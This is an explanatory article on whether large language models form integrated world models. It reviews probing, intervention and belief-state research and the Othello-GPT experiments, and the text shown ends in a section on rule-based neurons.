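# Integrated world models in large language models and their transfer across modalities

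## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it mainly to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models answer questions about geography, physics and people, although nobody writes facts about these subjects into them by hand, and researchers disagree about what in the network makes that possible.

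Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that a network which predicts enough text well comes to hold a single connected model of the world behind the text. He says it learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts his view with that of several researchers who attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a position in between, in which the models learn "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb that each work in particular situations, some of which contradict others.

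### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the text so far is "She knocked the glass off the table and it". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 45% to "shattered", 25% to "broke", a little to "bounced" and next to nothing to "Tuesday". During training the true next token is on record, and an automatic procedure nudges the adjustable numbers so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. The procedure then moves to the next place in the text, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

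P(x₀, …, xₙ) = P(x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀) · … · P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in this objective refers to glasses or gravity. Anything the network learns about them is a by-product, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the result implicit world modelling.

The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to every list in two steps, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information from "glass". A second step transforms each list separately and often retrieves stored facts. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into probabilities. The list at a given layer for a given token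 is called an *activation*, and if a world model exists anywhere during a prediction, the activations have to carry it. Activations come without labels, since developers choose how the network learns but not what these numbers stand for.

### Three meanings of "world model"

People use the phrase "world model" for different things, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. Mitchell's essay explains a scale by Jacob Andreas, of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they help to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. Predicting how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun became five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

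In the weakest sense, a world model is a store of facts, such as that glass is brittle or that Lyon is in France. This store can be large and accurate but still static, containing nothing about the particular glass in a given story.

Others mean an internal state that tracks a situation. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) illustrates this with an old test story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top and Penny objects that he already has one. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 continued the story with Penny adding that he will get a top and Janet announcing that she will buy him one. The continuation stays on topic and the right person speaks next, but the conversation makes no sense. Later models get this story right. A reader avoids the mistake by keeping track of who is present, what they own and where things are, and by updating that record with each sentence. If Janet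 gives Jack the top, the reader infers that Jack has it and Janet no longer does, even if no sentence says so. The top could still be purple or green, so the text remains compatible with many *possible worlds*, or complete ways things could be, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

In robotics and game-playing, "world model" usually means a simulator that predicts what an action would cause. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives before it moves. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied this idea to machine learning by training a network to predict the next compressed frame of a shooting game from the current frame and the player's move. They then trained a small controller entirely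 inside that simulation. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to count as solving it.

The simulator sense has a standard mathematical form: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T that takes a state and an action to probabilities over next states. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits this form if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and T appends the token to the text. This is correct, but it does little to settle the dispute, which is about how the network produces each token. T only adds that token to the text, so whether the glass breaks depends entirely on which token the network produces.

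### Five parts of the claim

"Language models have an integrated world model" bundles together five statements that can come apart:

1. There is a model: some activations stand for the state of things, and the network uses them to predict.
2. Its parts cohere, so that a change in one belief changes the beliefs that depend on it.
3. It is abstract: it captures what different cases share, such as a law, and applies that to new cases.
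4. It carries over to other modalities, meaning other kinds of data, such as images or robot movements.
5. It supports action: the system chooses steps towards a goal according to their expected consequences.

When a network reads that a glass has slid off a table onto a stone floor, it might produce "shattered" merely because the word often follows such sentences in print, in which case it has no model of the event. A second network's activations might mark the glass as broken, but three sentences later it may still have somebody drink from that glass. This network has a model, but the model's parts do not constrain one another. A third might get everything about the glass right, including the spilled water and the danger to bare feet, but fail on an invented brittle object because it stored what happens to glasses without the rule about brittle things and hard floors. A fourth might have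 the rule in verbal form but fail to apply it to a photograph of a vase at the edge of a shelf. Finally, a household robot could avoid all these failures and describe the coming accident correctly, but still not move the vase to prevent it.

The abilities on this list need not be acquired in order. For example, a machine trained only to catch falling glasses acts well in that one situation without any general rule or any words.

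Coherence already mattered to Craik, who supposed that neural patterns representing incompatible things could not all stay active together. In practice, coherence makes a system more robust. A system with one consistent street map can route around a closed road, as Quanta Magazine notes, while one with separate directions for every corner may have none for the detour.

Abstraction needs a similar qualification, because which details are worth keeping depends on the purpose. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* distinguishes general abstractions, which help to predict future states, from goal-oriented ones, which keep only what is relevant to the next action. A robot clearing a table, for example, can ignore the colour of a glass. A network that discards such details may therefore do its task well but score poorly on a test of whether it represents the whole scene.

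Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers in an imperfect simulator of a video game. When they set the simulator's randomness very low, its monsters stopped shooting fireballs. Controllers trained in that version survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player making random moves. More randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, and the average in the real game rose to 1,092 steps. A model that predicts familiar data accurately may therefore still be unreliable for choosing actions, because a search for good actions also finds the places where the model is wrong.

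All five parts are matters of degree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, suspect that a general-purpose system will have at most *local* world models, which operate for only some inputs. They also expect many networks to combine a real model with miscellaneous shortcuts. Evidence of a shortcut therefore does not rule out a world model, but it does count against the claim that one integrated model produces the system's behavior.

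### Four kinds of test

A probe is a small model that predicts a property, such as whether a glass described in a text is broken, from a language model's activations. To build one, researchers run the unchanged language model on many texts for which they already know the property, and record the activations h at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the property from h. The probe usually has the linear form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training adjusts only W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. Finally, they test the probe on texts that were not used to train it.

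The probe has to be simple because, as Andreas points out, a large one could learn to interpret the story by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the language model. The probe's score also has to be compared with a baseline. In one of his experiments, the texts were instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. A probe recovered the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 63%.

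*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews stricter controls. In a control task, researchers assign random labels to words and train the same kind of probe to predict them, which it can do only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complex ones. Li and colleagues also probe the input data, because if an equally simple probe can read the property directly from there, the network has not learned it in any interesting sense.

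Even a selective probe may detect something other than the property it was meant to detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that worked on the sentences used to train them but failed on negated ones. They had probably picked up a feature that merely accompanies truth in simple sentences. The paper concludes that a successful probe still establishes a correlation, and that the failure of every probe anyone tries is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. A single failure is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring absence from low accuracy, since the network may encode the property in a form that the chosen probe cannot read.

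No probe can establish that the language model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately, without reference to the model's own predictions. If the state of the glass were readable from one half of an activation and all later layers drew only on the other half, the probe would score perfectly, but the state of the glass would have no effect on the next word. Ravichander and colleagues, whose experiments Belinkov describes, found a similar result in practice. They built training sets in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it from the resulting networks.

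**Interventions.** To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One way is removal. If w is the direction along which the probe reads "broken", they replace h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the component of h along w and leaves the rest. Elazar and colleagues did this with grammatical properties, as Belinkov reports, and found that a property could be easy to probe for and yet its removal need not hurt word prediction much. Another way is to swap: take the component from a story in which the glass breaks, insert it while the network processes a story in which the glass lands on a cushion, and see whether somebody now fetches a broom. Researchers can also fix the value outright. Li and colleagues recall a network trained on Amazon reviews in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. With that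 neuron held at zero the network wrote negative continuations, and with it held at one, positive ones.

A successful intervention is the best evidence that a network uses a representation. Interventions can also test coherence, by changing one belief and checking whether its consequences change with it. Negative results are harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Barez and colleagues also note that removal can leave traces or damage neighbouring concepts. Even when an intervention succeeds, its effect may not recur in other layers or kinds of text, and a direction that steers the output may not be the only way the network represents the information.

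**Behaviour on altered tasks.** Researchers keep the task the same but change a detail that should not matter, or one whose effects a system with a real model could predict. Mitchell's essay describes a system that played the video game Breakout very well, but very badly once experimenters moved the paddle by a few pixels. It had evidently relied on pixel patterns and had no concept of a paddle. In another case, a network for judging photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often contained one.

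A failure of this kind exposes a shortcut that ordinary test scores had hidden, but the network may still have a world model that the shortcut overrides. Success is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they do not consider that a model of the game. Researchers who define a world model by behaviour would object less to calling it one. A complete table is infeasible for anything much larger than tic-tac-toe, so good performance across many alterations is evidence for a model, provided the altered cases were not in the training data.

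**Learning speed on new tasks.** A system that already represents the relevant state should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests this by postulating a world model, which consists of a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to each input x. It then constructs small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, y = g(φ(x)), gives them to the trained model, and examines how the model extends them to new inputs. For example, a handful of stories could be labelled by whether someone needs a broom. A network that represents breakage should generalise from glasses to plates without further examples, while one that relies on the word "glass" should not.

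The method is well suited to testing abstraction and transfer between modalities, where researchers can measure whether training on text reduces the number of images or robot movements that a network later needs. But a network may also learn faster because earlier training gave it generally useful features, or simply better starting values than random numbers, and neither amounts to a model of the domain. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare the network with one that starts from scratch, and preferably also with one that has had just as much earlier training on data that lack the structure in question.

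## The argument from predicting text to modelling the world

Probes, interventions and altered tasks examine one network at a time. A more general argument, which needs no experiment, concludes that any network good enough at predicting text must have a world model. In its simplest form it has three premises:

1. Modelling is transitive, so anything that models a model of reality also models reality itself.
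2. Language models reality.
3. The network models language.

Therefore the network models reality.

Few people dispute the third premise, since language models are trained to predict language. The usual example for the second is that "dogs are mammals" occurs more often in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals. Log files, timestamps and experimental records depend on events even more directly. But writers also choose their subjects. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore safe landings, so a network that treated the frequency of words as the frequency of events would have a very distorted picture of air travel. To learn about the world from text, a predictor has to account for writers' habits.

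The first premise is too strong. Spelling, grammar and cliché depend little on the subject of a text, so a network could predict them well, and in a fair sense model language, without capturing any facts about dogs. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that the network also captures the features of text that depend on the world. Its supporters point to the training objective, arguing that once a network predicts grammar and cliché well, many of its remaining errors concern what the text is about.

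The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training a network to predict text can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a network predicting each line from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write up an experiment after seeing the result, while the network has to predict it. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

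Yudkowsky concludes that the networks' task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Commenters on the essay objected that such comparisons depend on the standard of performance. They argued that nobody predicts the signals in their own retina perfectly either, so human life also contains prediction tasks with no upper limit. Even if this objection is right, text prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though a network may fall well short of what training rewards. Yudkowsky says that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, will not manage the list for sizeable primes.

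The most ambitious version of the argument concerns the limit of training, where prediction error is as low as it can be. Its supporters compare a network in that limit to the laws of physics. Someone who has recorded enough trajectories of thrown stones can infer a law that is much shorter than a table of the recordings and also covers throws that nobody made. Similarly, the network would have learned a rule for how any situation described in text continues. Supporters call such a network a *simulator* and distinguish it from the characters it produces, as one distinguishes gravity from a falling stone. On this view, a character who insists that the Earth is flat is no evidence that the network lacks a model of the Earth, because the network also has to predict what flat-Earthers write. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, since a supporter can attribute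 any wrong answer to a character.

### How text makes some worlds more likely

Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to the idea that text constrains the possible worlds. Let w be a possible world and x the text so far. Then

P(w | x) = P(x | w) · P(w) / Σ P(x | w′) · P(w′)

where the sum runs over all worlds w′. P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of the world before reading, and P(w | x) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. A world gains probability if it made the text more likely than the other worlds did on average. The forecast for the next token is an average over worlds, weighted by their posteriors:

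P(next token | x) = Σ P(next token | x, w) · P(w | x)

Suppose a diary contains one word a day, "wet" or "dry", and its author lives in one of two worlds. In world A each entry is "wet" with probability 0.8, and in world B with probability 0.2. The two worlds are equally likely at first. After one "wet", the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the probability that the next entry is "wet" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

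| Diary so far | Probability of world A | Forecast for "wet" | Expected penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| wet | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| wet, wet | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| wet, dry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column shows why training favours this kind of inference. The standard penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A predictor given the correct world would have an average penalty of 0.72 bits a day, compared with 1 bit for one that made no use of the diary. Working out the world from the text can therefore reduce the average penalty by up to 0.28 bits a day.

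No diary reduces the probability of B to exactly zero. Text rules out a world only if that world could not have produced the text. Otherwise, the text makes that world less likely.

Coherence follows from the same rule. Suppose the river is high in world A and low in world B. A single "wet" in the diary then raises the probability of a high river from 0.5 to 0.8, although the diary never mentions a river. An ideal Bayesian predictor is therefore integrated by construction, since each piece of evidence changes its probabilities for everything that depends on which world is the actual one. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks come close to this ideal.

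### Belief states inside networks

An ideal reader of the diary needs to carry only one number from day to day, the probability of world A. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the corresponding numbers in the activations of trained networks. They generated their training data with *hidden Markov models*, which are simple machines with a few hidden states that emit a token each time they move from one state to the next. The network sees only the tokens. A *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far, and the term does not imply that anything believes in the human sense. If the row of numbers η is the current belief state, then after token x it becomes

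η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to any state, including itself. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the diary the hidden state never changes, so the table for "wet" has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.1), and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.8, 0.2), as before.

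One of these machines had three hidden states and three tokens. Each of its belief states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer, the attention-based type of network used in language models, and recorded its final activations, each a list of 64 numbers. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of these activations that best matched the ideal belief states, and the fractal appeared in that slice. It emerged gradually during training and remained clear when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

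For this machine, the probabilities of the next token have much the same layout as the belief states, so the network might have stored only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second machine, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping information that it would need only later, although its training rewarded just one prediction at a time. This information was spread across the layers, and recovering it required combining the activations from all of them.

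These machines had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The researchers also did not change the activations to test whether the output changed accordingly, so the evidence comes only from probes, though with unusually strong controls. The experiments show that training tends to produce this layout, but good prediction does not strictly require it, because somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

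A belief state for everything that natural language describes would need far more numbers than an activation contains, so a language model would have to compress it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found one way transformers do this. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five as separate. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about ten dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

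Tracking the processes separately loses nothing if they are independent once the tokens are known, so the researchers also introduced dependencies that separate tracking cannot capture. The networks still tracked the processes separately at first, which made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually. This matters for the claim of integration because a network that tracks each part of its world separately lacks the links through which one belief would change another. The networks seem to add those links late, and only where they improve prediction.

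Researchers have since moved towards more natural data. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million parameters only on this text. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified the right direction 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising traces of each direction in recent words, and knowing how the hidden variable moves adds only about 0.08.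 The arrangement of the eight directions in the network's activations is stronger evidence that it learned how the variable moves, because the true ring order fitted that arrangement best out of 2,520 possible orders.

Existing language models also infer hidden quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After roughly 100 numbers, the model's forecasts matched the curve's centre and spread, and its activations lay on curved surfaces ordered by these two quantities. When the researchers moved the centre from 300 to 700, the centre of the forecasts soon followed. The spread of the forecasts first widened, as it should while the evidence is ambiguous, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards a new centre also distorted the spread, but moving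 them along the curved surface largely preserved it. The model's output therefore depends on these representations, at least for lists of numbers.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, applied similar methods to stories. After each sentence, they asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the rating question, and adding a suitable direction to the activations shifted the ratings. Because the probes predicted the model's own ratings, the result is evidence that the model has a consistent internal state, though that state may not represent the story accurately.

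Finding belief states that nobody planted or asked about is much harder. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of the 13 most promising groups, position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did, in at least one of two samples. None of three random control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson intervened on it, and most of the real groups that qualified for the intervention test had scores that overlapped with those of the control groups. The groups seem to track matters such as grammatical person, syntax and formality. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and so far it concerns properties of the language more than the state of the world it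 describes.

### From the limit to networks of finite size

Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence, one token after another. An attention step processes all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. In the diary, one "wet" raises the probability of world A by 0.3. Adding 0.3 twice to the starting value of 0.5 gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability; the correct value is 0.94. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that small transformers do compute such sums, giving less weight to more distant tokens. The result is a fractal that differs from the ideal one, which the processing step after attention then reshapes into a close match. The network's design thus forces it to approximate Bayes' rule, in a way that the researchers could predict in detail.

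More training does not remove the approximation. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on a three-state machine of the same kind for 10 million steps each. The error in reading the ideal belief states from their activations fell steadily, roughly in step with the prediction error. In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the belief error rose again late in training and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this network was approaching a representation close to the ideal one, since a finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior. If this gap appears with only three hidden states, the argument cannot rely on a language model reaching the ideal for the whole world.

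An approximately correct model can still be useful, so these results do not defeat the argument, but they weaken its claim that predicting text must lead to modelling the world. A finite network has limited capacity, so training favours the parts of a world model that most reduce the average penalty. A regularity that affects one token in a billion reduces it by almost nothing. In the example of the list of primes, factoring the products would also reduce the penalty very little, and it would require a very long computation.

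Even the lowest possible average penalty determines a network's predictions only for the kinds of text that occur in training. Two networks that make identical predictions on such text can differ on everything else. The physics comparison has the same weakness, because many candidate laws can fit every recorded throw and still disagree about throws at speeds nobody has tried.

### What text leaves open

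Supporters of the argument concede that text may fit many universes besides ours. If a world A* produces every possible diary with exactly the same probability as A but differs in something no diary reflects, the ratio of the two worlds' posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much the network reads. Shai and colleagues mention a strict version of this problem, in which infinitely many different hidden Markov models generate the same data. They reply that each process also has a smallest description, and that this is the one to expect in a network. Another reply is that a model can be useful without being uniquely correct. Engineers build bridges with classical mechanics, although it is not the final truth about nature. This reply is persuasive where the remaining worlds differ only in ways that never matter, but much less so for a robot that has to know how slippery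 a particular glass is when no text has recorded it.

The corpus also contains contradictions. One critic describes it as a babel of unreliable opinions and doubts that imitating all of them produces a coherent model of anything. The usual reply is that the writer's identity is also a hidden variable. Suppose a diarist in the dry world B always writes the opposite of the truth. The diarist writes "wet" with probability 0.8, exactly like an honest diarist in world A. A reader could never tell the two apart from the diary alone, but might be able to from other writing by the same person. Shai and colleagues make a related point about chatbots, where a network has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. Supporters add that fact and fiction usually differ in style and presentation, so a network can learn which texts report events. This answers the objection to having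 a world model at all, but it gives less support to the claim that the model is integrated, because a network that predicts each community of writers well might keep a separate picture for each and never reconcile them.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more philosophical objection. In their 2020 thought experiment, retold in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on land. It learns the patterns in their signals and eventually sends replies that pass for human. Bender and Koller hold that it still does not understand what happens above the water, and that more complicated queries would expose this. They define meaning as the link between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate by them. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*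 (2023) points out that, by this definition, a system that handles only forms does not understand. The paper also objects that the octopus test has severe drawbacks like those of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

The thought experiment contains a definition and a prediction. The definition leaves open whether the octopus has a world model in the sense used here, which requires only an internal structure that tracks states of affairs and supports prediction. From the diary, an octopus could learn that there are two kinds of place, how each behaves and which one the writer probably lives in, without any idea that "wet" has to do with water. It lacks a connection between this structure and things outside the text, but if the structure is right, a few labelled photographs might supply one. The prediction, that complicated queries would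 expose the octopus, is empirical and depends on how much can be learned from the signals. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) offers some evidence against it on a very small scale. In its experiments, shuffled wording made a word's position a poor clue to the hidden cause behind it, yet small networks tracked the evidence for that cause even in contexts absent from their training.

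Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argue that language carries too little information about the physical world. On their view, people can communicate in so few words because they already share a large stock of unspoken knowledge from seeing, moving and handling things. By Bayes' rule, text conveys knowledge only to the extent that the knowledge changes what people write, so the objection is strongest for physical skills. Knowing how to catch a slipping glass hardly changes anyone's sentences, so even an ideal reader would learn little about it, whereas the fact that glass breaks on stone affects many stories. Supporters of learning from text reply that people pass on most of their intellectual work in language, though they accept that tacit skills may be missing. Both positions allow that a system trained on text could model history or chemistry well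 but manual skills poorly. LeCun has turned to models that learn from video instead.

Shortcuts, such as the retrieval of memorised patterns that Mitchell describes, pose the most practical problem. In the diary example, a predictor that looks only at the previous day's word has a loss of about 0.90 bits a day, which is a third of the way from ignoring the diary (1 bit) to knowing the world for certain (0.72 bits). To reduce its loss further, it has to combine evidence from many days, so continued training does push it beyond the crudest shortcut.

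But a network can combine evidence without having anything that looks like a world model. In this example the probability of world A after any diary is 4ᵏ / (4ᵏ + 1), where k is the number of "wet" entries minus the number of "dry" ones, so a network that only tracks k would make perfect forecasts. Here k and the belief state carry the same information, so there is no point in asking which of them the network "really" has. The difference between local rules and a world model matters in richer domains, where local rules can come close to the ideal forecasts on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones, as happened with a network trained on New York taxi routes. Either could produce a low prediction error, so the argument makes a world model plausible but cannot establish that a particular network has one.

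## Othello and chess: tracking a board from a list of moves

A board game is a small world whose exact state researchers know after every move. In the best-known test of whether a network tracks that state, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, and two players, black and white, take turns adding discs. Each move has to trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn. A move can change squares far from the new disc, and those changes don't appear in the list of moves. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of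 discs that may have flipped several times.

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The training data did not include the board or the rules, or indicate that A4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games by expert players.

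On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on expert games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the remainder still had an error rate of 0.02%, even though it had never seen the test games. Some of the board positions in those games can also arise from other sequences of moves, however.

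### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. They tried linear probes and slightly larger nonlinear ones. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
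|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it was not computing the board itself from traces of the moves. Training had evidently added information about the board to the activations, but in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. Suppose square E6 holds a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black:

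h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original disc. Then they took the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it.

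Across 1,000 positions, the network's predictions after the edit had an average of 0.12 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have included such a board, so memorised links between move sequences and next moves cannot explain the result. The network must compute legal moves from its record of the squares.

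### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network, which predicts moves for both players, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whichever colour that player has. This explains the failure of the linear probes more simply than the earlier idea that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

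Suppose E6 holds a black disc and the next two moves leave it alone:

| Player to move | Colour of E6 | Network's record of E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine |
| White | black | yours |
| Black | black | mine |

Even when a disc keeps its color, the model's record of it switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the product m·t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when m and t are both +1 or both −1, and adding the conditions for these two cases gives c > 0. Adding the conditions for the two white cases gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which probably explains why it succeeded.

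Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were 99.6% accurate when trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for black and white. Editing the board also became much easier. Adding a fixed "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the original method, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors. Some of the network's attention steps alternate in the same way, drawing only on one player's moves.

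However, much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a program could predict each square from who had played there and when, without computing any flips. It was right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white scored below that baseline, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board therefore holds against a much stricter baseline than the untrained network, provided the probe labels squares as "mine" and "yours", as the network does.

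### A board made of local rules

These results don't show how the network works out the board. In 2024, researchers who traced its computations found that it uses a collection of narrow rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than one procedure for flipping discs that it applies along every line after each move. One neuron, for example, implements a rule about four particular squares. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires in some situations where it should not, and later layers have to correct the result.

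The same researchers listed 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. For about 75% of these arrangements, they found a neuron, in one of three later layers, that detected the arrangement almost perfectly and was tied to that one move. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because edge and corner squares rarely become available early. The model's record of a square often switched back and forth across the early layers, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up and cancelling out.

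Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, and succeeded reasonably well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. They then switched off the neurons that detected a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons thus do roughly what the rules describe, but most of the moves kept a substantial probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

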